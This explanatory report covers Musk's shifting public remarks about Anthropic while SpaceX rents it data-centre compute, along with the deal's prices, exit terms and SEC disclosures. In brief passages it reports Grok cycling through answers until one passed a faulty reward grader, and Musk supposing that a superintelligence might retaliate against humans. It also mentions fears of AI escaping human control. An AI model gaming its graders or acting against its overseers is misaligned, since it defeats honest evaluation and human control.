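# Elon Musk's criticism of Anthropic while SpaceX sells it computing power

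## The companies, the data centres and how they came to do business

Elon Musk runs SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company whose artificial intelligence business makes the chatbot Grok. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, competes with that business. Musk spent the early months of 2026 attacking Anthropic in public, at one point calling it "misanthropic and evil". In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre. By November, Anthropic was one of SpaceX's largest customers, and Musk was mocking Anthropic's fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

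Some observers see SpaceX's sale of computing power to Anthropic, a company Musk has criticised, as ordinary trade. Others see it as a sign that Musk's own AI fell behind, as leverage over a competitor, or as inconsistency by Musk, Anthropic or both. Choosing between these readings requires knowing who the companies are, what SpaceX rents out, and the order of events.

### Anthropic, xAI and SpaceX

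Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. People use its AI model, Claude, through a chat window, a programming tool called Claude Code, or software that other companies build with it. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put Anthropic's run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) above $30 billion in May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

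Anthropic also warns that the technology it builds could end in catastrophe. Its leaders worry that people will use powerful models to make weapons, and that systems more capable than humans could escape human control. They build such systems anyway, arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, so it is better for the leading developers to take the danger seriously.

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The two men were fighting that case in court the week SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*).

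Musk founded xAI in 2023 and released the first version of Grok that November. The fullest official account of why he did so is in SpaceX's *S-1/A* of June 2026, an amended version of the registration statement (S-1) that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It describes Grok as a "truth-seeking" model, built on Musk's mission of enabling humanity to understand the universe. That account was written to help sell shares, and xAI also gave Musk a competitor to OpenAI, which he sued in early 2024.

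By early 2026 xAI's parent company, which also owned the social network X, was in poor financial shape. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt, little revenue compared with SpaceX, and well-funded rivals. Figures that SpaceX later filed broadly support this description. In 2025 the AI business, including X, took in $3.2 billion and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on capital projects, more than SpaceX spent that year on its rockets and Starlink satellite network combined.

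SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX accounted for $1 trillion of the combined $1.25 trillion valuation and xAI for $250 billion, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (2026, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The AI operation is now called SpaceXAI.

Four months later, on 12 June 2026, SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company had raised some $75 billion at $135 a share, then the largest initial public offering in history. The stock closed its first day up 19%, which valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their important contracts, and without that rule outsiders might still not know what Anthropic pays.

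### Compute, chips, training and inference

SpaceX sells Anthropic compute, the industry's word for the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Compute consists mostly of specialised chips and the electricity to power them, but it also includes networking, storage and cooling. The chips in this case are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at once. AI models require the same kind of processing.

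A lab uses its chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the lab builds the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Training a big model can tie up tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The computing it requires grows with the number of customers, and since 2024 it has also grown with the difficulty of their questions, because labs found that a model gives better answers when it does more computation before replying.

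Much the same hardware can train an AI model or run one to answer users' questions, so Anthropic can rent a data centre that xAI built to train Grok and use it to run Claude.

SpaceX first agreed to supply Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, or over 220,000 GPUs. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, each GPU draws about 1.4 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric room heater running constantly. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

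### Colossus 1 and Colossus II

Musk's AI company, xAI, built two large data centres in the Memphis area, and SpaceX acquired both when it acquired xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has the best dated record of their construction, based on satellite images, permits, drone pictures and company statements. Its power figures are estimates, and it reckons that about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

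Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024. SpaceX reports that xAI brought the first cluster of chips online in 122 days and compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. This was very quick, though the comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed because the benchmark is for building on an empty site and xAI started with the shell of a factory.

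By February 2025 the site held about 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 50,000 of the slightly newer H200s. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 B200s, each of which Epoch AI counts as roughly two and a half H100s. That brought the total to about 230,000 chips and 340 megawatts, at an estimated capital cost of $12.9 billion. Capacity dipped that autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, but recovered by November. Gas turbines supplied part of the power, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed their permit.

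Colossus II is newer and much bigger, with sites in Memphis and, just over the state line, Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that land clearing was under way by the end of February 2025 and that a first cluster of about 110,000 chips was running by October. A second cluster of the same size had followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips had been added by mid-June.

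| | Colossus 1 | Colossus II |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | April 2024 | February 2025 |
| First large cluster running | August–September 2024 | October 2025 |
| Power for computing, mid-June 2026 | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| Capacity, counted in H100 chips | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Estimated capital cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Users, summer 2026 | Anthropic | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

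All the figures in the table are from Epoch AI. Colossus II has about four times the computing capacity of Colossus 1 but uses less than three times the electricity, because its chips are about a generation newer. It is still under construction, and Epoch projects that it will reach about 1,530 megawatts in early 2027. In November 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus II as the second-largest AI data centre it tracks, behind New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The gap between them is under 100 megawatts, which is well within the margin of error, so the order could easily be reversed.

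SpaceX said in its prospectus that the two sites had a combined capacity of 1.0 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) at the end of March 2026, while Epoch's estimates for early April add up to about 830 megawatts. The difference is within Epoch's stated uncertainty. SpaceX calculated this capacity by multiplying the number of installed chips by each chip's rated power draw, so the figure does not show how heavily the chips were being used.

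### How the deal came about

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was short of computing power. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Amodei told a developer conference on 6 May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. Paying customers were complaining about usage limits. Anthropic had already signed large agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but much of that capacity was not yet available, and Google's would not start to arrive until 2027.

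SpaceX had a finished data centre to offer. In a post on X quoted by Morningstar, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic, had come away reassured, and was then content to lease them Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". The construction record is consistent with this, since by April Colossus 2 had two clusters running and about twice the computing capacity of Colossus 1. However, that capacity does not prove that training had moved, or show how much use Musk's company had been making of Colossus 1 beforehand.

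The two companies announced the agreement on 6 May 2026. Anthropic said that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, that the chips would be available within the month, and that it was raising usage limits for Claude the same day. Neither company gave a price. Anthropic also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, but neither company is committed to this. SpaceX does not expect to begin launching AI satellites before 2028 and has cautioned investors that the idea may never make money.

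On that day, Colossus 1 appeared to be for Claude and Colossus II for Grok. Two weeks later, on 20 May, SpaceX publicly filed its S-1. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, the company disclosed that its contracts with Anthropic covered capacity at both sites, at a price it then gave as $1.25 billion a month. It also said that it was training Grok 5, its next major model, at Colossus II. SpaceXAI therefore still uses Colossus II for Grok, but it shares the site with Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, and with its competitor Anthropic, so any chip there that runs Claude is unavailable for Grok.

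### Timeline

- September 2025: Musk writes that winning was never among Anthropic's possible outcomes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026).
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces a valuation of $380 billion, and Musk calls it "misanthropic" on X.
- 6 May 2026: Anthropic and SpaceX announce the agreement for Colossus 1.
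- 20 May 2026: SpaceX discloses the monthly price and Anthropic's access to Colossus II.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading on the Nasdaq.
- 8 July 2026: SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5 to the public.
- 9 July 2026: Musk says he was "clearly wrong" about Anthropic, reports Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*.
- 11 November 2026: Musk's mockery of Anthropic's fears makes news in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).
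- 20 November 2026: Anthropic's SEC filings show up to $120.5 billion in spending on SpaceX capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).
- 26 November 2026: SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, reports Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

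## What Musk has said about Anthropic

Nearly everything Musk has said about Anthropic has been in short posts on X, usually replies to other people. Context matters because some lines that later circulated as verdicts on the company began as jokes about a headline. Musk posts constantly, and the public record includes only the posts that journalists picked up. A gap of several weeks may mean that he said nothing about Anthropic, or that journalists found nothing worth quoting.

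### Attacks, September 2025 to March 2026

In September 2025 Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). By "winning" he could have meant having the best model, the most customers or something grander, but on any of these readings he gave Anthropic no chance.

By January Musk was both criticizing and praising Anthropic. The company had reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude, which xAI's engineers had been using for programming. On 15 January Musk called this a "helpful motivator" for xAI and "not good for their karma", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. He also wrote that "Anthropic has done something special with coding". This was almost four months before SpaceX had anything to sell to Anthropic, so his respect for its product predates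 the contract.

A week later, Musk joked about Anthropic's name. The company had published an updated "constitution" for Claude, which sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. Musk responded that "any given AI company is destined to become the opposite of its name", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk mocks Anthropic’s AI ethics push* (2026). "Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being, so the opposite would be misanthropic, or hating humans. The remark also fits his complaint about OpenAI, which he was suing for abandoning its purpose. On 30 January he repeated the joke, writing that "fate loves irony" and that the most ironic outcome for Anthropic would be to become the most misanthropic company of all. He didn't accuse Anthropic of having done anything in either post.

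In February, on the day Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, Musk replied to the announcement. He told the company that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men", called this "misanthropic and evil", and added "Fix it." He also said that Anthropic had been doomed from the moment it chose its name, and ended with "The Name of the Wind", the title of a fantasy novel in which knowing a thing's true name gives power over it. The post drew at least a million views within hours.

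In the post, Musk applies "misanthropic and evil" to the alleged prejudices of Anthropic's models, though people who quote the phrase usually present it as his opinion of the company. His demand to "Fix it" implies that Anthropic could remove those prejudices. The wording that Fox Business quotes includes no example or test result that anyone could check. He criticised the company more directly in other remarks that month. Fortune (2026) reports him writing that the lab hated Western civilisation, and 新智元 lists three further insults, which translate roughly as smug, sanctimonious and hypocritical.

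Musk's charge about training data also dates from February, but sources disagree about what prompted it. 新智元 combines it with his reply to the funding announcement. The newsletter Neural Foundry links it to a separate dispute that began on 23 February, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Musk retorted that Anthropic had itself stolen training data "at massive scale" and that settling the resulting claims had cost it billions. The later date is more likely, because his remark fits as a response to Anthropic's accusation, and the funding-day post as Fox Business quotes it doesn't mention data.

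This charge had a stronger factual basis than the one about bias. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, though Musk exaggerated the amount by speaking of billions. He was partly accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, arguing that a company with its history had no standing to complain of theft.

In early March the prediction market Polymarket posted that, according to Amodei, Claude "may or may not have gained consciousness" and had begun to show symptoms of anxiety. Musk replied, "He's projecting," suggesting that Amodei was attributing his own anxiety to a machine. In the interview behind the post, Amodei had said only that he was not sure whether his company's models were conscious, according to Norman-Diamond (2026), in *Tech company at odds with Pentagon warns its AI possibly gained consciousness*.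 Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. According to 新智元, Musk asked that same month whether any company was more hypocritical than Anthropic.

### Reassurance in May and a retraction in July

Musk changed his public tone when the companies announced the Colossus 1 agreement on 6 May. He said that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed, and that nobody had set off his "evil detector". Willison, who reproduced the post, pointed out that Musk had previously "delighted in" calling the company misanthropic. Euronews (2026) noted that Musk added a caveat to this praise about SpaceXAI's rights under the deal, which affects how far he could use the contract against Anthropic.

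Musk's May post was about Anthropic's staff, whom he had met and judged well-meaning. In February he had complained about what Claude supposedly says and values, and well-meaning people can still build a biased model. He did not say in May that Anthropic had corrected the fault, as he had told it to, or that he had been mistaken about it.

On 22 May, sixteen days after the announcement, Musk made fun of Anthropic's technology again. He posted a clip of a chimpanzee using a hammer and nails, with the caption "Humans using Mythos as seen by Mythos". Claude Mythos was the Anthropic model then drawing attention for its skill at cybersecurity and autonomous programming. Business Today (2026) called the post a swipe and said that many users took it as one. But the joke only works if Mythos is so capable that its users look like apes beside it, so it could also be taken as a compliment to the model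 or a dig at its users. Still, Musk did not seem worried about teasing a new customer, whose monthly payments SpaceX had disclosed only two days earlier.

In June, Musk praised Anthropic for "useful intelligence", though at the end of the month he said his next model, Grok 4.5, was close to Claude Opus and might pass it.

Musk retracted his criticism most clearly on 9 July. An X user had argued that SpaceXAI now had a model to rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8, that Anthropic depended entirely on computing power rented from SpaceXAI, and that Musk could therefore "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Zimmermann reported that Musk replied, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic." Musk called the company "obviously currently the leader in AI", said that nobody had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, and said he expected a Mythos 2 soon. He also said that he would not cut Anthropic off in a way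 that badly hurt it, and cited the conduct of his other businesses as evidence of his character, including Tesla's decision to open its patents and chargers to others.

凤凰网's *马斯克对这家公司态度大变，称搞垮它不是我的风格* (2026) reports that the user had attached Musk's own September 2025 post about winning. "Clearly wrong" therefore refers to the prediction in that post, as does everything he wrote next about leadership and the quality of the models. He did not mention bias, stolen data or hypocrisy, so headlines about a general reversal on Anthropic overstate what he took back. His use of "currently" also leaves open the possibility that Grok will overtake Anthropic's models.

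Outlook Business observed that Musk did not explain what had prompted the change. He did not explain the timing, but he justified his new view by saying that Anthropic's models were better than anyone else's. The public had only recently been able to test this. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, restricted access after the Trump administration imposed export controls, and restored it once the Commerce Department lifted them. Musk had forecast failure in September 2025, but by July he had new evidence that was unrelated to Anthropic's payments for SpaceX's computing power.

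### Agreement and mockery, August to November 2026

On 14 August the investor Gavin Baker, an early backer of SpaceX, said on the technology podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, alongside governments. Baker did not think this would happen, and joked that Anthropic was a long way from landing rockets. David Sacks, one of the hosts, took the story as a sign of hubris. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called it completely false. 瓦砾村夫 recounts in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (2026) that Douglas posted a passage from one of Amodei's essays that warns against concentrated economic power, and argued that governments should not allow any company so much influence. Amodei and Musk also responded.

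On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that developers should slow the rate at which AI becomes more capable so that safety work can catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading labs with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that there eventually be a global agreement that includes China. Musk's whole response was "Dario is right." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) described this response and an endorsement by Altman, the head of OpenAI, as support from two of Amodei's main competitors.

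Altman's endorsement included a promise that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators, while Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to nothing. Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by saying them, and that neither he nor Altman had defended the idea in the days after President Trump denounced its premise as a "sick conspiracy". That is a reasonable complaint about Musk's resolve, but it gives little reason to doubt his sincerity, because in 2023, long before Anthropic was a customer, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

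He was warmer still on 10 October, speaking to Tesla owners at the company's Texas factory. He said he agreed with part of Anthropic's thinking, that people should treat AI carefully and well rather than abuse it, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026). He had been reading records of Grok's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores the model's answers and the model adjusts to score higher. The program sometimes rejected correct answers, and Grok would then try one answer after another to find one that passed. Musk thought the written reasoning read like that of a person answering with a gun to his head. He worried that a superintelligence might one day retaliate for long mistreatment, though he still thought a good outcome was the most likely.

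Seven months after laughing at Amodei over a headline about anxious models, Musk described his own model, Grok, as close to desperate and credited Anthropic with taking such things seriously. Of all his changes of mind about Anthropic, this is the hardest to attribute to money, because nobody needed him to say it and it reflected badly on how his own company trains Grok.

A month later, on 11 November, IBTimes UK described a post in which Musk again mocked Anthropic, sarcastically raising the possibility that it would itself create the superintelligence it fears. This is the outlet's paraphrase and the sarcasm is partly its own reading, so it deserves less weight than the remarks available in Musk's words. It is unclear what prompted the post or whether Anthropic answered. If Musk was replying to a new warning from Anthropic, he was disputing its right to issue one, but a stray joke would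 amount to little more than his January line about fate and irony.

The same article contrasted the post with a payment of $1.25 billion a month, a figure that was by then out of date. SpaceX had reported that price in filings in May and June. Anthropic's October filing puts the figure at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

Nine days later, when Anthropic's filings disclosed up to $120.5 billion in spending on SpaceX capacity, IBTimes UK put "misanthropic and evil" in the headline next to the sum. Musk had said this in February, before Anthropic was paying him, but a reader could easily have thought he was saying it about a current customer. *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that on 23 November, less than two weeks after the news of his mockery, Musk said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of computing capacity.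 That is about ten times what SpaceX had reported in March for its two Memphis-area sites combined.

### What became of each charge

Musk has made different kinds of complaints about Anthropic, with different outcomes. In the table, "dropped" means he is not known to have repeated or retracted the charge since May.

| Charge | When he made it | What he did with it by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
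| Anthropic cannot win | September 2025 | Withdrew it in July |
| Claude is biased against whites, Asians, heterosexuals and men | February 2026 | Dropped it |
| Anthropic took its training data | February 2026 | Dropped it |
| Anthropic is hypocritical, or fated to become what it opposes | January to March 2026 | Eased off in May, returned to the theme in November |
| Anthropic may create a dangerous superintelligence | November 2026 | Newly explicit |

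Musk explicitly withdrew the prediction. His "evil detector" remark less directly takes back the suggestion that the people running Anthropic are malign, but it does not address his complaint about Claude's prejudices. If Musk believed in February that Claude hated several large groups of people, he has since changed his mind, decided that Anthropic has corrected the problem, or stopped saying what he still believes. He has not said which. The last would be the most damaging to him, because SpaceX now supplies the chips on which Claude runs.

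Musk could more easily drop the accusation about data. He had made it to embarrass Anthropic during its dispute with the Chinese companies, and he had less reason to repeat it once that dispute was out of the news.

Musk's November mockery is similar to his January jokes. In January he joked that a company named after humanity would end up hating it, and in November that a company afraid of superintelligence would end up building it. The November joke has more substance because it refers to Anthropic's actual work, though whether it is fair is a separate question, and it could also be made about Musk. It does not contradict "Dario is right", because a person can agree that the technology is dangerous and still find it funny, or infuriating, that the man issuing the warning is among those building it.

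### Whether the contract bought his silence

In the popular account, Musk abused Anthropic until it began paying him, and then he stopped. 新智元 asks in a subheading whether he changed his attitude because he had become Anthropic's landlord. Analysts who spoke to Fortune in May instead connected the deal with SpaceX's approaching sale of shares. SpaceX had filed confidentially on 1 April, was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, and could now show investors a famous AI customer. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook made a similar argument to Axios and added that renting out idle chips would spare SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down. On this view, Musk had strong business reasons, as SpaceX's chief executive, to be polite about Anthropic.

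Musk did not fall silent about Anthropic after the deal, though some of the dates fit that claim. The last reported attack before the deal is from March, the friendly post coincides with the deal, and the cruder accusations have not come back. But the chimpanzee post came on 22 May, two weeks after the contract and three weeks before the share sale, when a careless remark could have hurt him most. If that post seems too mild or ambiguous to count, the November one is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's expected payments had by then more than doubled from the figure filed in the spring, so if money were keeping him quiet, November should have been among his quietest months.

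Musk's praise and mockery of Anthropic do not closely follow the financial calendar. The theory could still explain what he said in November if he only needed to restrain himself until the shares were sold and was free to speak after 12 June. But that would not explain his remarks in September and October, or his most generous statement about Anthropic, which he made in July, when SpaceX was already listed.

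The deal may still have changed the kind of thing Musk says about Anthropic. Before May he called its models evil and accused the company of theft. Since then he has teased it, disagreed with it and several times praised it, but he is not known to have repeated either accusation. The reason may be the contract or, as Musk himself says, the meetings with Anthropic's staff. The two came too close together for the dates to show which. His explanation is simple, but it is also what a seller would say about a buyer he had recently insulted. The improvement in Anthropic's models explains why he withdrew his forecast, but it has no bearing on whether Claude is biased or where its training data came from. He has gone quiet on those two subjects, and a commercial motive is still a possible explanation.

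Anthropic also probably did not need to pay for Musk's silence. It signed with SpaceX in May because it was short of computing power, three months after Musk had called its models evil. Musk also talked about selling it another 10 gigawatts within two weeks of mocking it. Neither company seems to have treated his posts as a reason not to do business.

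## What Anthropic pays and how either side can leave

Neither company has published the contracts, so outsiders know the terms from summaries in each company's SEC filings and from posts by Musk that do not quite match them. The terms have changed. Under those SpaceX described in its spring 2026 filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and either side could leave by early November. According to Anthropic's October filing, the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month and neither side can leave before April 2027.

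### The terms of May and June 2026

The companies signed on 3 May, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compares companies' filings and discloses that it uses Claude in its research. Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which gave no price, length or exit terms.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online, according to the passage Willison reproduced from SpaceX's 20 May S-1. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly price to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

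Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* presents Anthropic's access to Colossus II as a later expansion of the deal, citing Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer. Brown wrote on X that Anthropic would add GB200s, a newer type of Nvidia chip, there throughout June.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 105,000 more than Anthropic had announced for Colossus 1 alone. It also added an opening period of three months, after which either party could give 90 days' notice. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so SpaceX gets no rights to Claude. The final prospectus of 12 June repeated the price, the GPU count and the opening period.

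People usually put the total value of these terms at about $45 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) did. The exact total depends on which months are counted. July 2026 through May 2029 is 35 months, which comes to $43.75 billion at $1.25 billion a month. Adding May and June 2026 at full price brings the total to $46.25 billion for 37 months, but this is too high because those two months were discounted. Some reports, such as 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), give a lower figure of $42.5 billion. That covers 34 months and probably leaves out May 2029. All of these totals apply only if neither side leaves early.

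### Musk's "180-day lease"

On 28 May, eight days after the S-1 appeared, Musk described the contract on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that he had told Anthropic SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight". *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) quotes another post from that week, in which Musk wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". On 1 June he added that the deal might end, or that the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price.

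That week, the S-1's passage on Anthropic included an end date in 2029 and a 90-day notice period, but no 180-day term. On its face, either company could have given notice the day after signing.

The amendment of 1 June removed most of the discrepancy. Three months from 3 May is 3 August, and 90 days' notice from then ends on 1 November, two days later than 180 days from the signing. If Musk meant the shortest time the lease could last, his number was right. But his word "thereafter" suggests that the 90 days follow the 180, which would put the earliest exit in late January 2027, and the amendment doesn't support that. The filing deserves more weight than the post, because SpaceX is liable to investors for misstatements in a registration statement and its lawyers will have worded it with that in mind.

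"Through May 2029" and "180 days" are most naturally read as the longest and shortest terms of the same contract. The difference mattered to anyone thinking of buying SpaceX shares, because SpaceX could receive anything from about half a year's fees to $15 billion a year for three years.

Musk's emphasis on how short the contract could be was a little odd two weeks before he sold shares to the public, because a three-year contract appeals more to investors than a six-month one. He may have wanted to correct the press or keep the option of using the chips for Grok. SpaceX's wording changed in the same direction. The Deep Dive quotes the May filing as presenting the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". In the June amendment's summary, SpaceX wrote of monetizing "a portion of the compute capacity" while remaining able to reallocate it to its own projects. "Unused" is a poor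 description of chips that SpaceX might want back, although the word may still appear elsewhere in the amended document.

The short term also helped SpaceX with its regulator.

### The SEC's question about the missing contracts

SEC staff wrote to SpaceX on 29 May, the day after Musk's posts. They noted the revisions SpaceX had made in response to an earlier comment, including the price of $1.25 billion a month, and asked "what consideration you gave to filing this agreement". Their wording suggests that SpaceX added the price only after the staff raised the subject. Deep Quarry, a newsletter that reviewed the correspondence, also asks how much of the disclosure about Anthropic was voluntary.

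Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K sets out which contracts a company must file publicly with its registration statement. A contract made in the ordinary course of business is exempt unless it falls into one of four categories. The category that concerned SpaceX covers contracts on which the company's business is "substantially dependent".

SpaceX replied through its lawyers on 1 June, the day it filed the amendment. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the reply at length. SpaceX argued that the agreements were ordinary-course contracts and that its business did not substantially depend on them. If they ended, it said, it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers, because frontier AI compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. It also said that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which it called "inconsistent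 with the substantial dependence requirement". It added that it had negotiated for a termination provision partly to have this flexibility.

The redeployment argument is fairly good. Four days after the letter, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs for $920 million a month from October, which shows that SpaceX could find another large buyer. But Cape Fear Advisors makes a reasonable case that SpaceX had yet to build the capacity it sold to Google, so the deal doesn't quite show that SpaceX could rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else at the same price.

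SpaceX's argument from the notice period is weaker, because a customer's right to leave makes the income less secure without reducing the seller's need for it. Cape Fear Advisors objected mainly to the size of the contract, which is worth $15 billion a year. That is about 80% of SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, and it comes from a customer that had paid nothing until May.

SpaceX went public on 12 June without attaching the agreements, so outsiders can't look up the reduced fee for the opening months or what SpaceX owes Anthropic if the chips stop working.

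### The October terms

The June terms allowed either company to give notice from early August, but they enlarged the deal instead. The first public sign came on 29 September, when Reuters reported on the draft prospectus Anthropic had submitted confidentially to the SEC. According to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, which relays the report, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $84.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, nearly double the sum people had inferred from SpaceX's May filing. Most of that spending could still be cancelled on 90 days' notice.

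By the time Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Anthropic explained that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. It expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December, after which the fees would be about $3.1 billion a month. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reported the same terms from an Anthropic filing on 10 November.

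The new monthly rate is 2.48 times the old one. Much of the increase presumably pays for additional capacity that Anthropic is still waiting for. Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor 钛媒体 gives a chip count for the October terms, so their accounts don't show whether the price of a given amount of compute went up or down.

The exit terms changed too. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but only after a non-cancelable period, which is now longer and ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic's filing gives only the months. If notice can be given from the start of those months, either side could leave the first agreement by 1 April 2027 and the second by 30 May. If it can be given only from the end of those months, the dates become 1 May and 29 June.

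| Document | Monthly price | Total if nobody leaves early | Earliest possible exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, 6 May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | 90 days after notice, with no opening period mentioned |
| SpaceX's amendment and final prospectus, 1 and 12 June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Early November 2026 |
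| Anthropic's confidential draft, reported 29 September 2026 | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice on most of it |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October 2026 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything, expected in December | Up to $120.5 billion | April to June 2027, depending on the agreement |

It is unclear which company wanted the longer commitment. In May, Musk said SpaceX had asked for the earlier, shorter one. By October, SpaceX had given up its freedom to take the chips back at short notice, and Anthropic had given up its freedom to leave. In return, Anthropic can count on the capacity through the winter and SpaceX can count on the fees.

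The amendment also means that SpaceX could not give the SEC quite the same answer today as it did in its June letter. In June, SpaceX could point out that either side would soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice. In late October, neither side could give notice for at least two months, and the sums were much larger. The letter described the terms at the time, so the amendment doesn't make it misleading.

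SpaceX's shareholders would have struggled to learn any of this from SpaceX. Its second-quarter report, filed on 4 August, described its cloud contracts collectively as cancellable on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". The prospectus had named Anthropic and specified three months. The third-quarter report of 22 October stated no material change to the second-quarter description. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as of 31 October, no SpaceX filing since the prospectus had named Anthropic. The new price became public because Anthropic was selling shares too.

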